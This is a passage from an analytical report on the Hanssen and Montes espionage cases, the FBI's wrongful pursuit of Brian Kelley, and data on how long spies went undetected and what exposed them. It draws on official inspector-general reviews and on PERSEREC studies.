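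He spent the next four years at FBI headquarters. He first prepared secret budget papers for Congress, then joined the Soviet Analytical Unit, where he could read about the FBI's most sensitive Soviet sources and technical operations. So he had a lot to sell when he wrote to the KGB in October 1985, shortly after returning to New York to run a surveillance squad. In 1987 he went back to the analytical unit as a supervisor, a job he later called "overwhelmingly attractive" because of what he could read there.

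This second period lasted until December 1991 and did the most damage. Hanssen gave the KGB American plans for nuclear war, a full list of double-agent operations, and the locations of KGB defectors in the United States. He also revealed that the FBI was investigating Felix Bloch, a senior American diplomat suspected of spying. Bloch's handlers warned him, and he escaped prosecution. The KGB paid Hanssen at least $500,000 and three diamonds. He told investigators that he stopped out of guilt, but the DOJ Office of the Inspector General doubts this, because the Soviet Union was collapsing and he knew that the FBI and CIA had just begun a joint search for a mole.

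In July 1993 Hanssen approached a GRU officer in a garage, introduced himself as an FBI agent who had worked for the KGB, and held out a package. The officer refused it. In 1999 Hanssen offered his services to Russian intelligence again, and it accepted. He was then the FBI's liaison with a State Department office that dealt with foreign embassies. By that time he had credit card debts, and his mother had told him she could not keep giving him money.

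Over the whole period he passed on about 6,000 pages and 26 computer disks. He never told the Russians his name.

### What he knew about the search for moles

The popular story that the FBI ordered Hanssen to hunt for himself has some basis. Between about 1987 and 1989, an FBI team conducted a study to try to settle old allegations that Soviet intelligence had spies in the bureau. Hanssen was a supervisor in the Soviet Analytical Unit for most of that time, and in some accounts he took part in the study. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General describes the study without assigning him any role in it.

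Whatever Hanssen did on the study, he had no need to steer it away from himself. He had started spying in 1979, and the team began with the oldest cases. By late 1988 it had analysed leads only from the 1950s and 1960s. It concluded that there had been two Soviet spies in the FBI before 1964, and the FBI abandoned the project in the summer of 1989.

In 1988 Hanssen gave the KGB a comprehensive review of what secret sources had alleged about moles in the FBI. Its cover sheet had an instruction to handle it with "the utmost caution". The KGB could learn from the review what its own people had revealed and which allegations the FBI took seriously.

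Another study, finished in November 1988, examined more than 50 FBI operations that had gone wrong since 1986. Hanssen had betrayed most of the important ones. The analysts took no position on whether the FBI had a mole and suggested that a spy in the CIA was more likely.

From 1995, Hanssen could follow investigations from his desk at the State Department through the Automated Case Support system, which held the FBI's computerised case files. His job took a few hours a day and nobody supervised him. He repeatedly searched the system for his own name, his address, and the places where he left packages for the Russians. The results reassured him and were accurate, because the FBI did not begin investigating him until late 2000.

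In the spring of 1999, Hanssen came across files on the FBI's search for a mole who was in fact Hanssen himself. The investigators had not meant to put such papers on the computer system, but staff uploaded many of them by mistake. Within a day he had the name of the suspect, a CIA officer. He later said he decided to warn the KGB to "save" this man, though it is hard to see how a warning to Moscow would have cleared the officer. Hanssen's debts are a more convincing motive. The files probably also made spying look safer, because they showed that the FBI was looking at another agency.

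### Warnings and missing controls

Hanssen gave his colleagues many reasons to keep him away from secrets. He disclosed sensitive information to a Soviet defector he was debriefing. A supervisor heard about it but wrote nothing down, and colleagues tried informally to tell Hanssen less.

In August 1990 Mark Wauck, an FBI agent and Hanssen's brother-in-law, heard that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in a drawer. He reported this and other suspicions to a supervisor in Chicago. Wauck and the supervisor later remembered the conversation differently, but the DOJ Office of the Inspector General believes that Wauck said enough to justify a follow-up. The supervisor dismissed the matter. The FBI had no rule requiring him to pass it on and no office that collected such reports.

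In 1992 Hanssen broke into the computer of the head of the Soviet section and copied a classified document. He grew nervous and reported the break-in himself, saying he had done it to demonstrate weak security, and his managers accepted this explanation. Five years later, questioners asked Earl Pitts, an FBI agent who had pleaded guilty to spying, if he knew of other spies, and he said he had heard about the break-in. The FBI did not follow up because it already knew about the incident. It should have reconsidered the incident once a convicted spy brought it up in answer to that question.

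The GRU officer whom Hanssen approached in 1993 reported it, and Moscow protested to Washington. The FBI learned from the protest that someone claiming to be one of its agents had offered secrets to Russia, but its investigation failed to identify him. Hanssen followed that investigation on the FBI's computers. Later, FBI technicians found a password-breaking program on his computer at the State Department. He said he had needed it to connect a colour printer, and nobody disciplined him.

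The FBI's formal checks were even weaker. In 25 years it never gave Hanssen a polygraph test or asked him for a detailed financial disclosure. After Ames's arrest in 1994, managers in the FBI's National Security Division proposed random polygraph tests, but the bureau's most senior officials refused, largely because they feared false alarms. The Los Angeles Times' *Report Details FBI's Security Failings and Missed Spy Signals* reports that the FBI was violating a presidential order requiring financial disclosures.

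Hanssen had one background reinvestigation, in 1996. It raised questions about his finances and his contacts with a Russian defector, and nobody resolved those questions. The FBI's case system could record who searched for what, but the bureau checked those records only after an allegation of wrongdoing.

### The investigation of Brian Kelley

Ames's arrest left some losses unexplained, including the warning to Felix Bloch. The FBI began searching for another mole and soon decided that he worked at the CIA. It settled on Brian Kelley, a CIA counterintelligence officer who had worked on the Bloch case. The public summary of the official review calls him only "the CIA suspect", but journalists named him after Hanssen's arrest, and he later spoke publicly about his experience.

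The DOJ Office of the Inspector General considers the initial choice of suspect understandable given the information available, but is much more critical of what the FBI did afterwards. Investigators believed that an objective, scientific process had led them to Kelley, so they were reluctant to reconsider. Such a process can rank only the people it includes, and the FBI never opened even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees, although it had information suggesting that the mole might be one of them.

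Poor records probably contributed to this. A search for a mole normally starts with a list of people who knew about the lost operations. In 1993 the joint FBI and CIA team produced a list of 40 CIA employees with access to the cases lost in 1985 and 1986, but it made no comparable list for the FBI. The bureau had controlled its documents so badly that it often could not tell who had seen a file. Its investigators could therefore build a case against a CIA officer more easily than against a colleague.

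The FBI pursued Kelley for about three years. Agents secretly searched his house and found a hand-drawn map of a local park with times marked on it. They mistook this record of his jogging for a plan of secret drops. Kelley passed a polygraph test. The FBI then sent a man with a foreign accent to his door to warn him that he was about to be arrested and offer him an escape plan. Kelley reported the visit to his superiors, which investigators took as a sign that he was an exceptionally disciplined spy. In August 1999 agents confronted him and questioned members of his family, and the CIA kept him away from work for about eighteen months.

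An innocent officer is more likely to report such a visitor than a skilled spy is, though the spy might also report him because he would suspect a trap. Suppose that nine in ten innocent officers would do so, and half of all guilty ones. Kelley's report should then have cut the odds of his guilt nearly in half, and three independent results of that strength would have cut them to about a sixth of their original level. The investigators made the same error as the CIA's Soviet division, which had counted Yuri Nosenko's accurate tips against him.

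Several senior FBI managers seriously doubted that Kelley was guilty, but they let the squad send the Justice Department a 70-page report, written as if there were no doubt, to ask whether prosecutors could charge him. The FBI also left out weaknesses in its evidence, so the department could not judge the case properly. The managers expected the department to decline to charge him. It was still reviewing the report when the FBI discovered that the mole was Hanssen.

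### The file from Russia

In 2000 the FBI bought the KGB's file on the mole from a former Russian intelligence officer, reportedly for about $7 million. Investigators hoped it would prove the case against Kelley. The file did not include the mole's name, because the KGB had never known it, but it did contain the mole's letters, a recording of a telephone call he had made to a KGB officer in 1986, and a plastic bag he had used to wrap documents.

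Agents who played the tape expected to hear Kelley's voice but recognised Hanssen's. An FBI analyst remembered Hanssen using an unusual phrase from General Patton that also appeared in the letters. The FBI laboratory then found two of Hanssen's fingerprints on the bag.

To keep watch on Hanssen, the FBI offered him a senior post at headquarters, which he took up on 13 January 2001. On 12 February agents found $50,000 that the Russians had left for him at a drop site. Six days later he left a package at another site, and agents arrested him, more than 21 years after his first delivery to the GRU. The FBI later exonerated Kelley. Hanssen pleaded guilty in July, agreed to cooperate with investigators, and received a life sentence the following May.

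### Whether the FBI could have found him itself

According to the Commission for Review of FBI Security Programs, a system for auditing computer use "would surely have flagged" Hanssen's searches. This is plausible, at least for his last years as a spy. An employee might look up his own name out of curiosity, but Hanssen would have struggled to explain why he also kept looking up his drop sites. However, the case system he searched dated only from 1995, after he had done most of the damage. He also knew how the FBI worked, and if he had expected an audit, he would probably have searched less, leaving the FBI less evidence to find.

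The FBI might have caught Hanssen earlier by checking his finances. In the late 1980s he put much of the KGB's cash into a savings account in his own name, at a bank a block from FBI headquarters. At home he hid cash in a gym bag, which sometimes held up to $100,000. Hanssen said that meaningful financial disclosure would have deterred him more than any other measure. He could have left the account off a disclosure form, but anyone who checked his bank records would have found deposits he could not explain. Investigators caught Ames partly through bank records, but they could also match his deposits to known meetings with a Soviet diplomat. Hanssen collected his money from hiding places, so the FBI would have needed other evidence of where it came from.

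There is less reason to think a polygraph would have exposed him. Ames passed his tests while spying, and the FBI discounted Kelley's result because it did not fit the bureau's theory. The prospect of a test might still have discouraged Hanssen, who said he would never have spied if he had thought the risk of detection was "very great".

The FBI could probably have caught Hanssen years earlier by looking into his finances, especially if someone had acted on Wauck's report in 1990. But it would have had to be willing to investigate its own staff. Even then, it would have been too late to save Martynov and Motorin, whom Hanssen betrayed in his first approach to the KGB and whom Ames had already named. The FBI identified Hanssen only because a Russian sold it the evidence.

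### What the FBI changed

The 2003 review made 21 recommendations. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2007) found significant progress on most of them, though some of the most important remained incomplete.

| Recommendation | Position in September 2007 |
|---|---|
| A unit that only looks for spies inside the FBI | The FBI had resisted for several years but had recently agreed |
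| A senior outsider in the FBI section that hunts spies | The CIA had agreed verbally to supply someone, but nobody had started |
| Polygraph tests for staff with access to secrets | In place, including random tests |
| Annual financial disclosure | About 10,000 employees had to file in 2006; the FBI hoped to cover all 19,000 with the highest access by 2008 |
| Monitoring of computer searches | Improved, but the old case system remained vulnerable and few staff had proper training on it |
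| One central store for damaging information about employees | Not yet working |
| Tracking of secret paper documents | The FBI had chosen to concentrate on digital files |
| A rule keeping possible suspects out of spy investigations | In force since October 2003 |

The FBI had put off technical repairs to the case system because it expected to replace the system, but it abandoned the replacement in January 2005. Fox News reported that an FBI assistant director promised to carry out the remaining measures but gave no timetable.

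Leandro Aragoncillo's case tested several of the new measures. He joined the FBI as an analyst in July 2004, after a polygraph in which he denied ever giving classified information to an unauthorised person. The examiner saw no sign of deception, but Aragoncillo had already passed secrets to Philippine officials while working on the vice president's staff. At the FBI, he found more secrets using the same case system as Hanssen.

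In November 2004, a colleague saw the words "Philippines" and "corruption" highlighted on his screen and reported it to the office's security officer, explaining that people were more cautious after Hanssen. The security officer walked through the room a couple of times, saw nothing unusual, and never considered checking the search records.

The following March, an immigration agency asked the FBI why Aragoncillo was involving himself in the case of a former Philippine police official the agency had arrested. The FBI treated this as possible misconduct rather than spying. By 6 July it had audited a month of his searches and found that he was looking up material unrelated to his work and regularly searching for his own name. It opened an espionage investigation a week later, eight months after his colleague had reported him.

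## Ana Montes: the spy who wrote the assessments

A colleague reported Ana Montes to security in April 1996, but the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) took about four and a half years to work out that she was a Cuban spy. Ames and Hanssen sold secrets that mostly came from other people's work. But Montes was the DIA's leading analyst on Cuba, so she could influence the American government's view of Cuba as well as tell Havana what the government knew.

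The fullest public account of the case is the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005), although officials blacked out much of it before release. The inspectors gathered more than 250,000 pages of documents and interviewed 78 current and former officials, as well as Montes.

### Recruitment and hiring

Montes joined the Justice Department as a clerk typist in 1979 and became a paralegal who handled requests for government records. From 1982 she also studied at Johns Hopkins University, where most of her teachers and fellow students shared her view that American support for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua was unjust. In the summer of 1984 a classmate who worked for Cuban intelligence asked if she would translate news articles about Nicaragua for some friends. That December she had dinner in New York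 with a Cuban intelligence officer and agreed at once to help Nicaragua through Cuba. In March 1985 she travelled secretly to Cuba by way of Madrid and Prague. (Americas Quarterly's *The Spies Nobody Knows* reports that the Justice Department later indicted another former official, Marta Velázquez, for allegedly taking her there.)

She applied to the DIA that June and started work on 30 September. During plea negotiations in 2002, her lawyer told prosecutors that the Cubans had directed her to the agency and helped with her application. Montes later insisted that applying was her own idea. She knew that the DIA, unlike the CIA, did not polygraph applicants.

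The agency's other checks found problems. In 1986 a background investigation raised concerns about falsification and Montes's trustworthiness, but officials could not agree whether the security office or the personnel office should handle them, and neither office acted. In 1991 Montes admitted that she had lied about her past when she applied. A reviewer still had some doubts about her honesty, but the lie was six years old and the agency renewed her access to secrets. The following March she used a privacy law to request her security file. The DIA gave it to her, and she photographed the investigators' reports for the Cubans.

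When Montes left the Justice Department, someone had also suggested that she was disloyal because she opposed American policy on Nicaragua. She told an investigator that a citizen had the right to disagree with her government. She was right about that, and an agency that dismissed everyone who disagreed with government policy would lose many honest analysts.

### Secrets she carried in her head

From about January 1986, Montes met her Cuban handlers in restaurants around Washington every two or three weeks. She had decided never to take a classified document out of the building, because guards searched bags at random and she did not want to leave a paper trail. She memorised what she read at her desk, then wrote it down or told her handlers in person. She also assumed the DIA could monitor her computer, so she looked up only subjects she could explain as part of her work.

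The inspectors found no evidence that she ever broke her rule about documents. Bag searches could not have caught her, and the kind of computer audit that might have exposed Hanssen would have shown only that she read about Cuba, which was part of her job as a Cuba analyst.

Montes could not memorise anything like the 6,000 pages that Hanssen handed over, but she understood what she read, so she could pass on the important part of a long report in a few sentences. She could also tell the Cubans what the Americans had failed to find out about Cuba's armed forces. A senior DIA official told The Washington Times that this was perhaps even more important than what the Americans did know.

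### Why her success protected her

Montes had arrived unable to tell a corporal from a colonel, but she learned quickly. In December 1990 the DIA gave her its award for meritorious civilian service. She took over the Cuba account in February 1993, and by the end of 1994 she had passed a polygraph test. She later received a certificate of distinction, one of the highest awards the head of American intelligence could give. The CIA's director, John Deutch, signed it, and his deputy, George Tenet, presented it.

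Her good work brought her harder assignments and access to more secret programmes, which gave her more to tell the Cubans. It also meant that the people who vouched for her relied on her. Five colleagues and supervisors spoke well of her in the 1991 reinvestigation. One supervisor knew her politics leaned left but never questioned her loyalty. When inspectors asked another about her going to outside discussion groups on Cuba, he said hearing different views made someone a better analyst.

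None of this was unreasonable, but the DIA could learn very little from it about whether she was a spy. A spy in her post had to work as hard as a loyal analyst who wanted to do the job well, since she would lose her access if she did it badly. Montes also had none of the unexplained wealth that eventually gave Ames away. According to the DIA official, the Cubans paid for her travel and a laptop. She lived alone in a modest flat.

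Her own managers were delighted with her, but analysts and managers outside the Defense Department rated her less highly. Some colleagues found her emotional and unyielding about Latin America, and people called her "la otra", the outsider, behind her back. But unpopular analysts with firm opinions are common in any research office.

### The colleague's complaint

Brothers to the Rescue was a group of Cuban exiles in Florida who flew small aircraft to look for refugees at sea. The group had also dropped leaflets that landed on Havana. On 24 February 1996, Cuban fighters shot down two of its aircraft in international airspace, killing four people.

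The day before, American officials had met representatives of the Center for Defense Information, a Washington think tank that had just taken retired American admirals and generals to Cuba. Montes had arranged the meeting. Around 25 February, one of the centre's representatives told the press that the American government shared the blame for the shootdown.

One of her coworkers suspected that Cuban intelligence had staged the whole sequence to influence American opinion, and that Montes was involved. He knew she opposed American policy towards Cuba. He had also heard that on the day after the shootdown, while she was helping with the crisis at the Pentagon, she had taken a phone call, become visibly agitated and gone home early. Montes said she had left because she was exhausted.

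He reported her in April, and a DIA special agent interviewed her on 13 November. She assumed at first that the interview was part of a routine clearance review, and relaxed when she realised it was about the shootdown. Other officials who knew about the meeting confirmed what she said. The agent could not substantiate the complaint, and in March 1997 the DIA finished her regular reinvestigation without noting any concerns.

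The coworker was right about Montes, but his theory about the shootdown may have been wrong. The inspectors published no evidence that she knew about the attack in advance. To check his theory, the special agent asked her questions that she could answer truthfully, much as the polygraph examiner had when he asked Ames about financial difficulties. A spy can arrange an innocent meeting, so establishing that the meeting was innocent did not settle whether she was a spy.

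Montes spent about two weeks advising the Joint Staff, the officers who support the country's most senior military commanders, on how to interpret Cuba's actions. This put her in a position to influence the American response and to tell Havana about it. Her advice is not public, so nobody outside the government can say whether she misled the Joint Staff.

### The FBI's unidentified agent

By April 1998 the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent somewhere in American intelligence. It knew the agent had travelled to Guantánamo Bay, the American naval base in Cuba. Investigators looked for travel records, but the military command responsible for air transport routinely destroyed them after six months.

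Early in the search, investigators thought the spy most likely worked at the CIA. The FBI believed the same about the mole who turned out to be Hanssen. An FBI supervisor later told the inspectors that his agents had the Defense Department on their list of possible employers but had not reached it yet.

Another of the FBI's clues was the word "safe". DIA analysts used a classified message system called SAFE, short for Support for the Analyst's File Environment. Someone from the DIA would recognise the name immediately, but an FBI agent had no reason to think of a computer system. According to the DIA, its own special agents identified Montes the same day they learned the basic facts of the FBI's case. Her travel vouchers confirmed a trip, apparently the one to Guantánamo.

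The DIA's agents began to focus on Montes in September 2000 and took her name to the FBI that October. The FBI rejected her as a suspect, and the agents needed several contentious meetings to change its mind. The inspectors thought a formal written referral might have persuaded the FBI sooner, but the DIA replied that the FBI usually took eight or nine months to answer one.

By then, the coworker's complaint had been in the DIA's files for more than four years. The FBI had known about the Guantánamo trip for at least two years, and in that time the DIA's investigators had not compared it with their own travel records. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General blamed indifferent managers, rivalry between agencies and personal rancour for the failure to share information. One counterintelligence official told the inspectors that "the only reason we caught her is because we got lucky".

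The FBI had a good reason to be careful about whom it told. If it had asked the DIA's experts on Cuba for help, it would probably have asked Montes. MI6 had made that mistake when it gave Volkov's letter to Philby. But the FBI could have told only the DIA's security investigators. During the investigation of Montes, at least 85 Defense Department employees knew about it. She told the inspectors in 2004 that she had never heard from anyone at the DIA that she was under suspicion, although she noticed people following her in the week before her arrest.

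Meanwhile, the National Intelligence Council, which Deutch had put in charge of reviewing sensitive human reporting, had accepted Montes for a research fellowship starting in January 2001. The DIA blocked the move by freezing all transfers, according to The Washington Times. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, her job would have included helping to choose bombing targets in Afghanistan. The FBI wanted more time to see whether she would lead it to other spies, but the DIA's director refused to wait. Agents arrested her at her office on 21 September. She pleaded guilty the following March and received a 25-year sentence.

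### What Montes gave away

Montes passed the Cubans the identities of four undercover American intelligence officers and details of military exercises and plans. The Miami Herald's *Book reveals Pentagon searched for second Cuban spy* summarises a book by Chris Simmons, a DIA counterintelligence officer who helped to identify her. According to the book, she also attended a three-day conference with most of the CIA officers who handled agents in Cuba. A CIA official told Simmons that she had probably learned where they worked and got a good idea of whom they were trying to recruit.

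Michelle Van Cleave, a former head of the office that carried out the damage assessment, told Congress in 2012 that Montes had "compromised all Cuban-focused collection programs", according to the Center for Free Cuba's *Ana Belen Montes was released from federal prison tonight*.

She may also have caused a soldier's death. Scott Carmichael, who led the DIA's investigation, writes that she told the Cubans about a secret American special forces camp she had visited in El Salvador in 1987. The Washington Times (2007) reports that guerrillas attacked the camp weeks later and killed an American soldier. The timing makes the connection plausible, but guerrillas fighting in the country might have found the camp without her.

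While investigating Montes, the DIA came to suspect a second senior official of spying for Cuba. Simmons is confident that the man was guilty, but the evidence was circumstantial and the agency let him retire without charges. Simmons says almost nobody was free to investigate him because they were busy questioning Montes and assessing the damage she had done. Without a trial or a confession, the public cannot know whether he was a spy.

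### The 1998 assessment of Cuba

The best-known report linked to Montes is the Defense Intelligence Agency's *The Cuban Threat to U.S. National Security* (1998), which Congress ordered by law in November 1997. The published text names no author. RealClearWorld's *Underestimating Cuba's Espionage Threat* (2008), an opinion article, says that she produced it "in large part", but no public record shows which sentences were hers.

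The same article gives the report's conclusion as "Cuba no longer poses a military threat to the United States". The DIA actually wrote that Cuba did not pose a "significant" military threat "at present", and added that Cuba could still endanger Americans in some ways. It also correctly warned that Cuba's economic troubles had done little to weaken its spying on the United States.

The report's judgements differ a good deal in how easily another analyst could have checked them.

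| Judgement | Evidence in the report | How easily others could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cuba's conventional military threat is negligible | Size and budget cut by about half after 1989; fewer than two dozen working MiG fighters; no working submarines; most army equipment in storage | Fairly easily, from satellite photographs and observed exercises |
| Cuba has little motive to fight except in its own defence | An attack would bring swift American retaliation, and Havana wanted better relations with its neighbours | With difficulty, because it concerns the leaders' intentions |
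| Attacks on protesters at sea or in the air are unlikely | Cuban restraint at exile ceremonies since the 1996 shootdown | Partly, from two years of Cuban behaviour |
| Cuba could support at least research on biological weapons | An advanced biotechnology industry | The industry was visible, but its purpose was harder to establish |

The DIA coordinated the report with the CIA, the State Department's intelligence bureau, the National Security Agency and the military's Southern Command. Defense Secretary William Cohen wrote in the Department of Defense's *Text of Transmittal Letter* (1998) that the DIA had also consulted the National Intelligence Council. He told Congress that he remained worried about Cuban spying, biological agents and instability after Castro. He also noted that the Cuban authorities had "miscalculated in the past", a fair warning against relying on two years of restraint.

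Americas Quarterly calls the report "discredited" and complains that a member of Congress was still quoting it years after Montes went to prison. Her conviction is a good reason to check the report again, but it does not show that the report was wrong about facts such as the number of working MiGs. There is no public sign that the DIA withdrew or formally confirmed the report after her arrest.

### Whether she slanted it

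Some officials told The Washington Times that the DIA's analysis had for years been biased towards showing Cuba as no threat. Connie Mack, who chaired a hearing recorded in the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Cuba's Global Network of Terrorism, Intelligence, and Warfare* (2012), said that Cuban intelligence tried to create that impression in the United States. Montes admired Castro and had the opportunity to help.

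Montes denied slanting her work. She told her debriefers that she had tried very hard not to say or write anything she could not support with available intelligence. Her plea agreement required her to tell the truth and take further polygraph tests, though she had already beaten one. Her account makes sense, because an analyst who kept making claims that her colleagues could disprove would soon have lost the job that made her useful to Cuba. But even if it is true, she could have supported every sentence in a report and still slanted it by leaving out contrary evidence.

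A loyal analyst would probably have reached the same main conclusion, because Cuba had lost its Soviet subsidies and its army was growing its own food. Eliot Engel, the senior Democrat at the 2012 hearing and a firm supporter of the embargo, said that Cuba had been much more dangerous during the Cold War.

The other agencies' agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because they had not worked independently of Montes. She represented the DIA in meetings between agencies, and her certificate praised her for strengthening a "collegial strategy" among analysts working on Cuba. If she told Havana how the Americans collected information, Cuban intelligence could also have misled analysts in every agency through the evidence they all used. Cuba had already run double agents successfully against American intelligence from 1978 to 1987. The DIA's investigators later said they had found convincing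 signs that Cuba used deception to support its agents.

This matters much less for the judgement about conventional forces. Cuba could not easily have faked the decline of an entire air force for satellites, and it would have been odd for a government that feared an invasion to hide its strength. Montes also feared an invasion of Cuba after the Americans invaded Panama. If she wanted to prevent one, she had reason to make Cuba look harmless, but also dangerous to attack. The 1998 report described a weak army and warned that paramilitary forces could make an invasion dangerous for the attacker. Both statements may well have been correct, so a loyal analyst could have written them too.

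Montes sincerely thought that Cuba was no threat to the United States, so she did not need to lie to write that it was militarily weak. Her work for the Cubans explains why she might have wanted to reach a particular conclusion, but it does not show that she would have reached a different one without them.

A reviewer would therefore learn more from many small choices than from one large conclusion. Suppose he finds forty places in her reports where the evidence was evenly balanced, and she chose the reading more favourable to Cuba in thirty of them. If she had no lean either way, she would choose it thirty or more times only about once in 900 such reviews. That would be strong evidence of a lean, but loyal analysts lean too, so he would need to see how her colleagues had handled similar evidence, preferably colleagues who had not relied on her. He should also mix her reports with theirs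 and remove the names, because a reader who knows that a spy wrote a paragraph will easily see slant in it.

The public record does not show that the government carried out a test like this. The damage assessment, finished in January 2005, concentrated on the secrets Montes had put at risk, though a senior DIA official said soon after her sentencing that reviewers were looking for slant in every product she had helped to write. The government does not appear to have published what they found. The judgement that Cuba's conventional forces were weak was probably sound. There is much less reason to trust her judgements about Cuban intentions, because they were harder to check and she had helped to shape the views of the people who might have disagreed.

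## How long detection took and what exposed the spies

Montes had worked at the DIA for 15 years when its investigators decided she was the Cuban agent. That was not unusually long among the best-known moles.

| Spy | First betrayal | Identified | Detection lag | First known warning | What settled the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim Philby | June 1934 | January 1963 | 28½ years | September 1945: Volkov's description of a Soviet agent in British counter-espionage | An old acquaintance's statement, then a partial confession |
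| Donald Maclean | 1935 | Spring 1951 | About 16 years | September 1945: Volkov's claim that two Foreign Office diplomats were spies | Decrypted Soviet cables |
| Aldrich Ames | April 1985 | October 1992 | 7½ years | About 1986: FBI questions about his missing reports on a Soviet diplomat | Bank deposits that matched his meetings with the diplomat |
| Robert Hanssen | November 1979 | Late 2000 | 21 years | August 1990: his brother-in-law's report of unexplained cash | The KGB's own file on him |
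| Ana Montes | December 1984 | September 2000 | Nearly 16 years | April 1996: a colleague's complaint | The FBI's clues about an unnamed Cuban agent, matched to DIA records |

Each lag starts when the spy agreed to help the other side or first gave it secrets. It ends when investigators became fairly sure who the spy was, which for Ames was 16 months before his arrest. Philby's lag would be about 17 years if it ended in 1951, when MI5 decided he was guilty, but his own service did not accept this until the early 1960s.

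Manuel Rocha went undetected the longest. An American diplomat, he served on the staff of the National Security Council in 1994 and 1995 and as ambassador to Bolivia from 2000 to 2002. *Former US ambassador sentenced to 15 years in prison*, by Salomon and Mustian, reports that prosecutors said he had worked secretly for Cuba since 1981. The FBI arrested him in 2023, about 42 years later. In the Justice Department's *Former U.S. Ambassador and National Security Council Official Charged*, Attorney General Merrick Garland called the case one of the "highest-reaching and longest-lasting infiltrations" of the American government. Rocha pleaded guilty, but his plea agreement left questions about his spying unanswered.

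About half of those 42 years came after he stopped being an ambassador, when he probably had less to offer Havana, so a long lag does not always mean that a spy did damage throughout. *Treason 101*, an undated US government training page, gives a clearer example. The authorities arrested Robert Lipka, a former National Security Agency employee, in 1996, which was 30 years after he left the agency and 22 years after his last contact with Soviet intelligence.

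### Evidence from the other side

Evidence from the other side exposed more of the long-serving spies than routine checks on staff did. The Americans found Maclean by decrypting Soviet cables and Hanssen by buying a file from a former Russian intelligence officer. Defectors and informants from the Soviet bloc gave away William Vassall, George Blake, Heinz Felfe and Edward Lee Howard.

Montes probably belongs with them. The Pentagon's inspectors did not publish where the FBI's clues came from, but a Cuban message or informant could have supplied the details about a trip to Guantánamo and the word "safe". The DIA then needed its own travel records to identify her from those clues.

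The pattern seems to extend beyond the famous cases. According to *Treason 101*, about half of the Americans with security clearances who were arrested for espionage were caught through a defector or a US agent or friend inside the foreign intelligence service. The page doesn't list the cases behind this figure.

Philby and Ames are the exceptions. Flora Solomon, an acquaintance Philby had once tried to recruit, settled the argument about him. The evidence against Ames came from American banks and from the FBI's records of a Soviet diplomat's meetings, but the CIA began looking for a leak only because the KGB had arrested the CIA's agents.

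Those FBI records also came from routine work, in this case surveillance of Soviet diplomats rather than a polygraph test or a background investigation. Such surveillance has caught many people who tried to become spies. In *Cold War Spies*, Taylor and Snow (1997) collected the cases of 139 Americans charged with spying during the Cold War or soon after it. One was Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer with heavy debts who offered radar secrets for $25,000 to a man he thought was a KGB officer but who worked for the FBI. Another was Daniel Richardson, a soldier who telephoned the Soviet embassy in 1987 after a demotion. The FBI intercepted the call, posed as the KGB and arranged to meet him.

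Embassy surveillance did not expose Ames because the CIA had given him permission to visit Soviet diplomats. Hanssen avoided it by writing anonymous letters and leaving his packages at hiding places. A spy who gets past this surveillance may go on for years, and little may then expose him except a leak from the foreign service he spies for. This helps explain why defectors and stolen files are so prominent in the famous cases, but it does not show that watching embassies is a poor way to catch spies.

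### Whether anyone joined up the warnings

Official reviews of these cases often found that different people had each held part of the answer, as happened with Ames, Hanssen and Montes. The records of Ames's meetings were in an FBI field office, while his deposits were in his bank statements. No FBI office could connect the brother-in-law's report about Hanssen with Hanssen's break-in to a colleague's computer. The DIA had a complaint about Montes, and the FBI knew about the Guantánamo trip.

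Philby's case is an exception, because better filing would not have helped much. By 1951 MI5 had put together enough to conclude that he was a spy, but MI6 would not believe it. Maclean's is a partial exception, because the only early warning that may have referred to him mentioned two unnamed diplomats, and MI6 gave it to Philby. But once the codebreakers had found the code name HOMER, investigators patiently pieced together the details until they identified Maclean.

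Acting on the first warning would also have prevented only part of the spying. Philby had been a Soviet agent for eleven years when Volkov made his offer. Hanssen had been spying for nearly eleven years, with a long break, when his brother-in-law spoke up, and Montes for more than eleven when her colleague complained. If the DIA had caught Montes in the week of the complaint, it would have stopped her only four and a half years sooner. Only Ames gave his colleagues something to question within about a year of starting to spy.

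Warnings are harder to find outside the famous cases. The Defense Department's Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC) has studied American spies since the 1980s. One of its studies, *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019), examined 83 people who took documents or other material from the department and were later convicted. Somebody had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in 32 of the cases, and had reported it in 23.

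The true numbers are probably higher, because Jaros and colleagues worked from public information, whereas investigators in the official inquiries into Ames, Hanssen and Montes could read secret files and question witnesses. An inquiry that interviews 78 officials will find warnings that never reach a newspaper. But the study does not support the claim that most spies had given somebody a clear warning.

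Jaros and colleagues also report that 65 of the 83 showed at least one of ten signs that specialists in preventing workplace violence look for. One sign, found in 20 people, was a setback at work, such as a demotion, that helped push the person towards stealing. But the researchers did not study loyal employees, many of whom also miss promotions or get demoted. The CIA made a similar mistake in the 1980s when it looked for errors only in the cases of agents who had been arrested.

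Telling others about the spying was a more useful sign. Of the 83 spies, 21 told someone other than an accomplice or handler what they were doing, and nine of those 21 told a colleague. A loyal employee has no spying to admit, so a report of such an admission should raise suspicion far more than a report of a bad temper or an expensive car.

Joining up weak signs can also produce a false alarm, as it did when the FBI built its case against Brian Kelley.

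### The spies who did not last, and the ones nobody has found

The five spies in the table are a poor guide to how long spying normally lasts, because longer cases get more coverage. A soldier whom the FBI arrests at his first meeting with someone posing as a Russian may get two paragraphs in a newspaper, while a mole who survives for twenty years gets several books. The fullest public figures are in another PERSEREC study, Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (2017), which covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences and groups them by when they started.

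| How long they spied | Started 1947–1979 (68 people) | Started 1980–1989 (74 people) | Started 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepted before passing anything | 9% | 39% | 28% |
| Less than 1 year | 20% | 13% | 21% |
| 1 to 4.9 years | 34% | 22% | 33% |
| 5 years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |

Across the three groups, the authorities intercepted 54 of the 209 people before they passed anything, and another 38 spied for less than a year. Together, these 92 people make up 44 percent of the total. Only 56, or 27 percent, spied for five years or more, as Ames, Hanssen and Montes did. Jaros and colleagues found a similar spread in the Defense Department. Of the 79 cases whose length they could determine, 32 lasted two years or less and 11, including Montes's, lasted more than ten.

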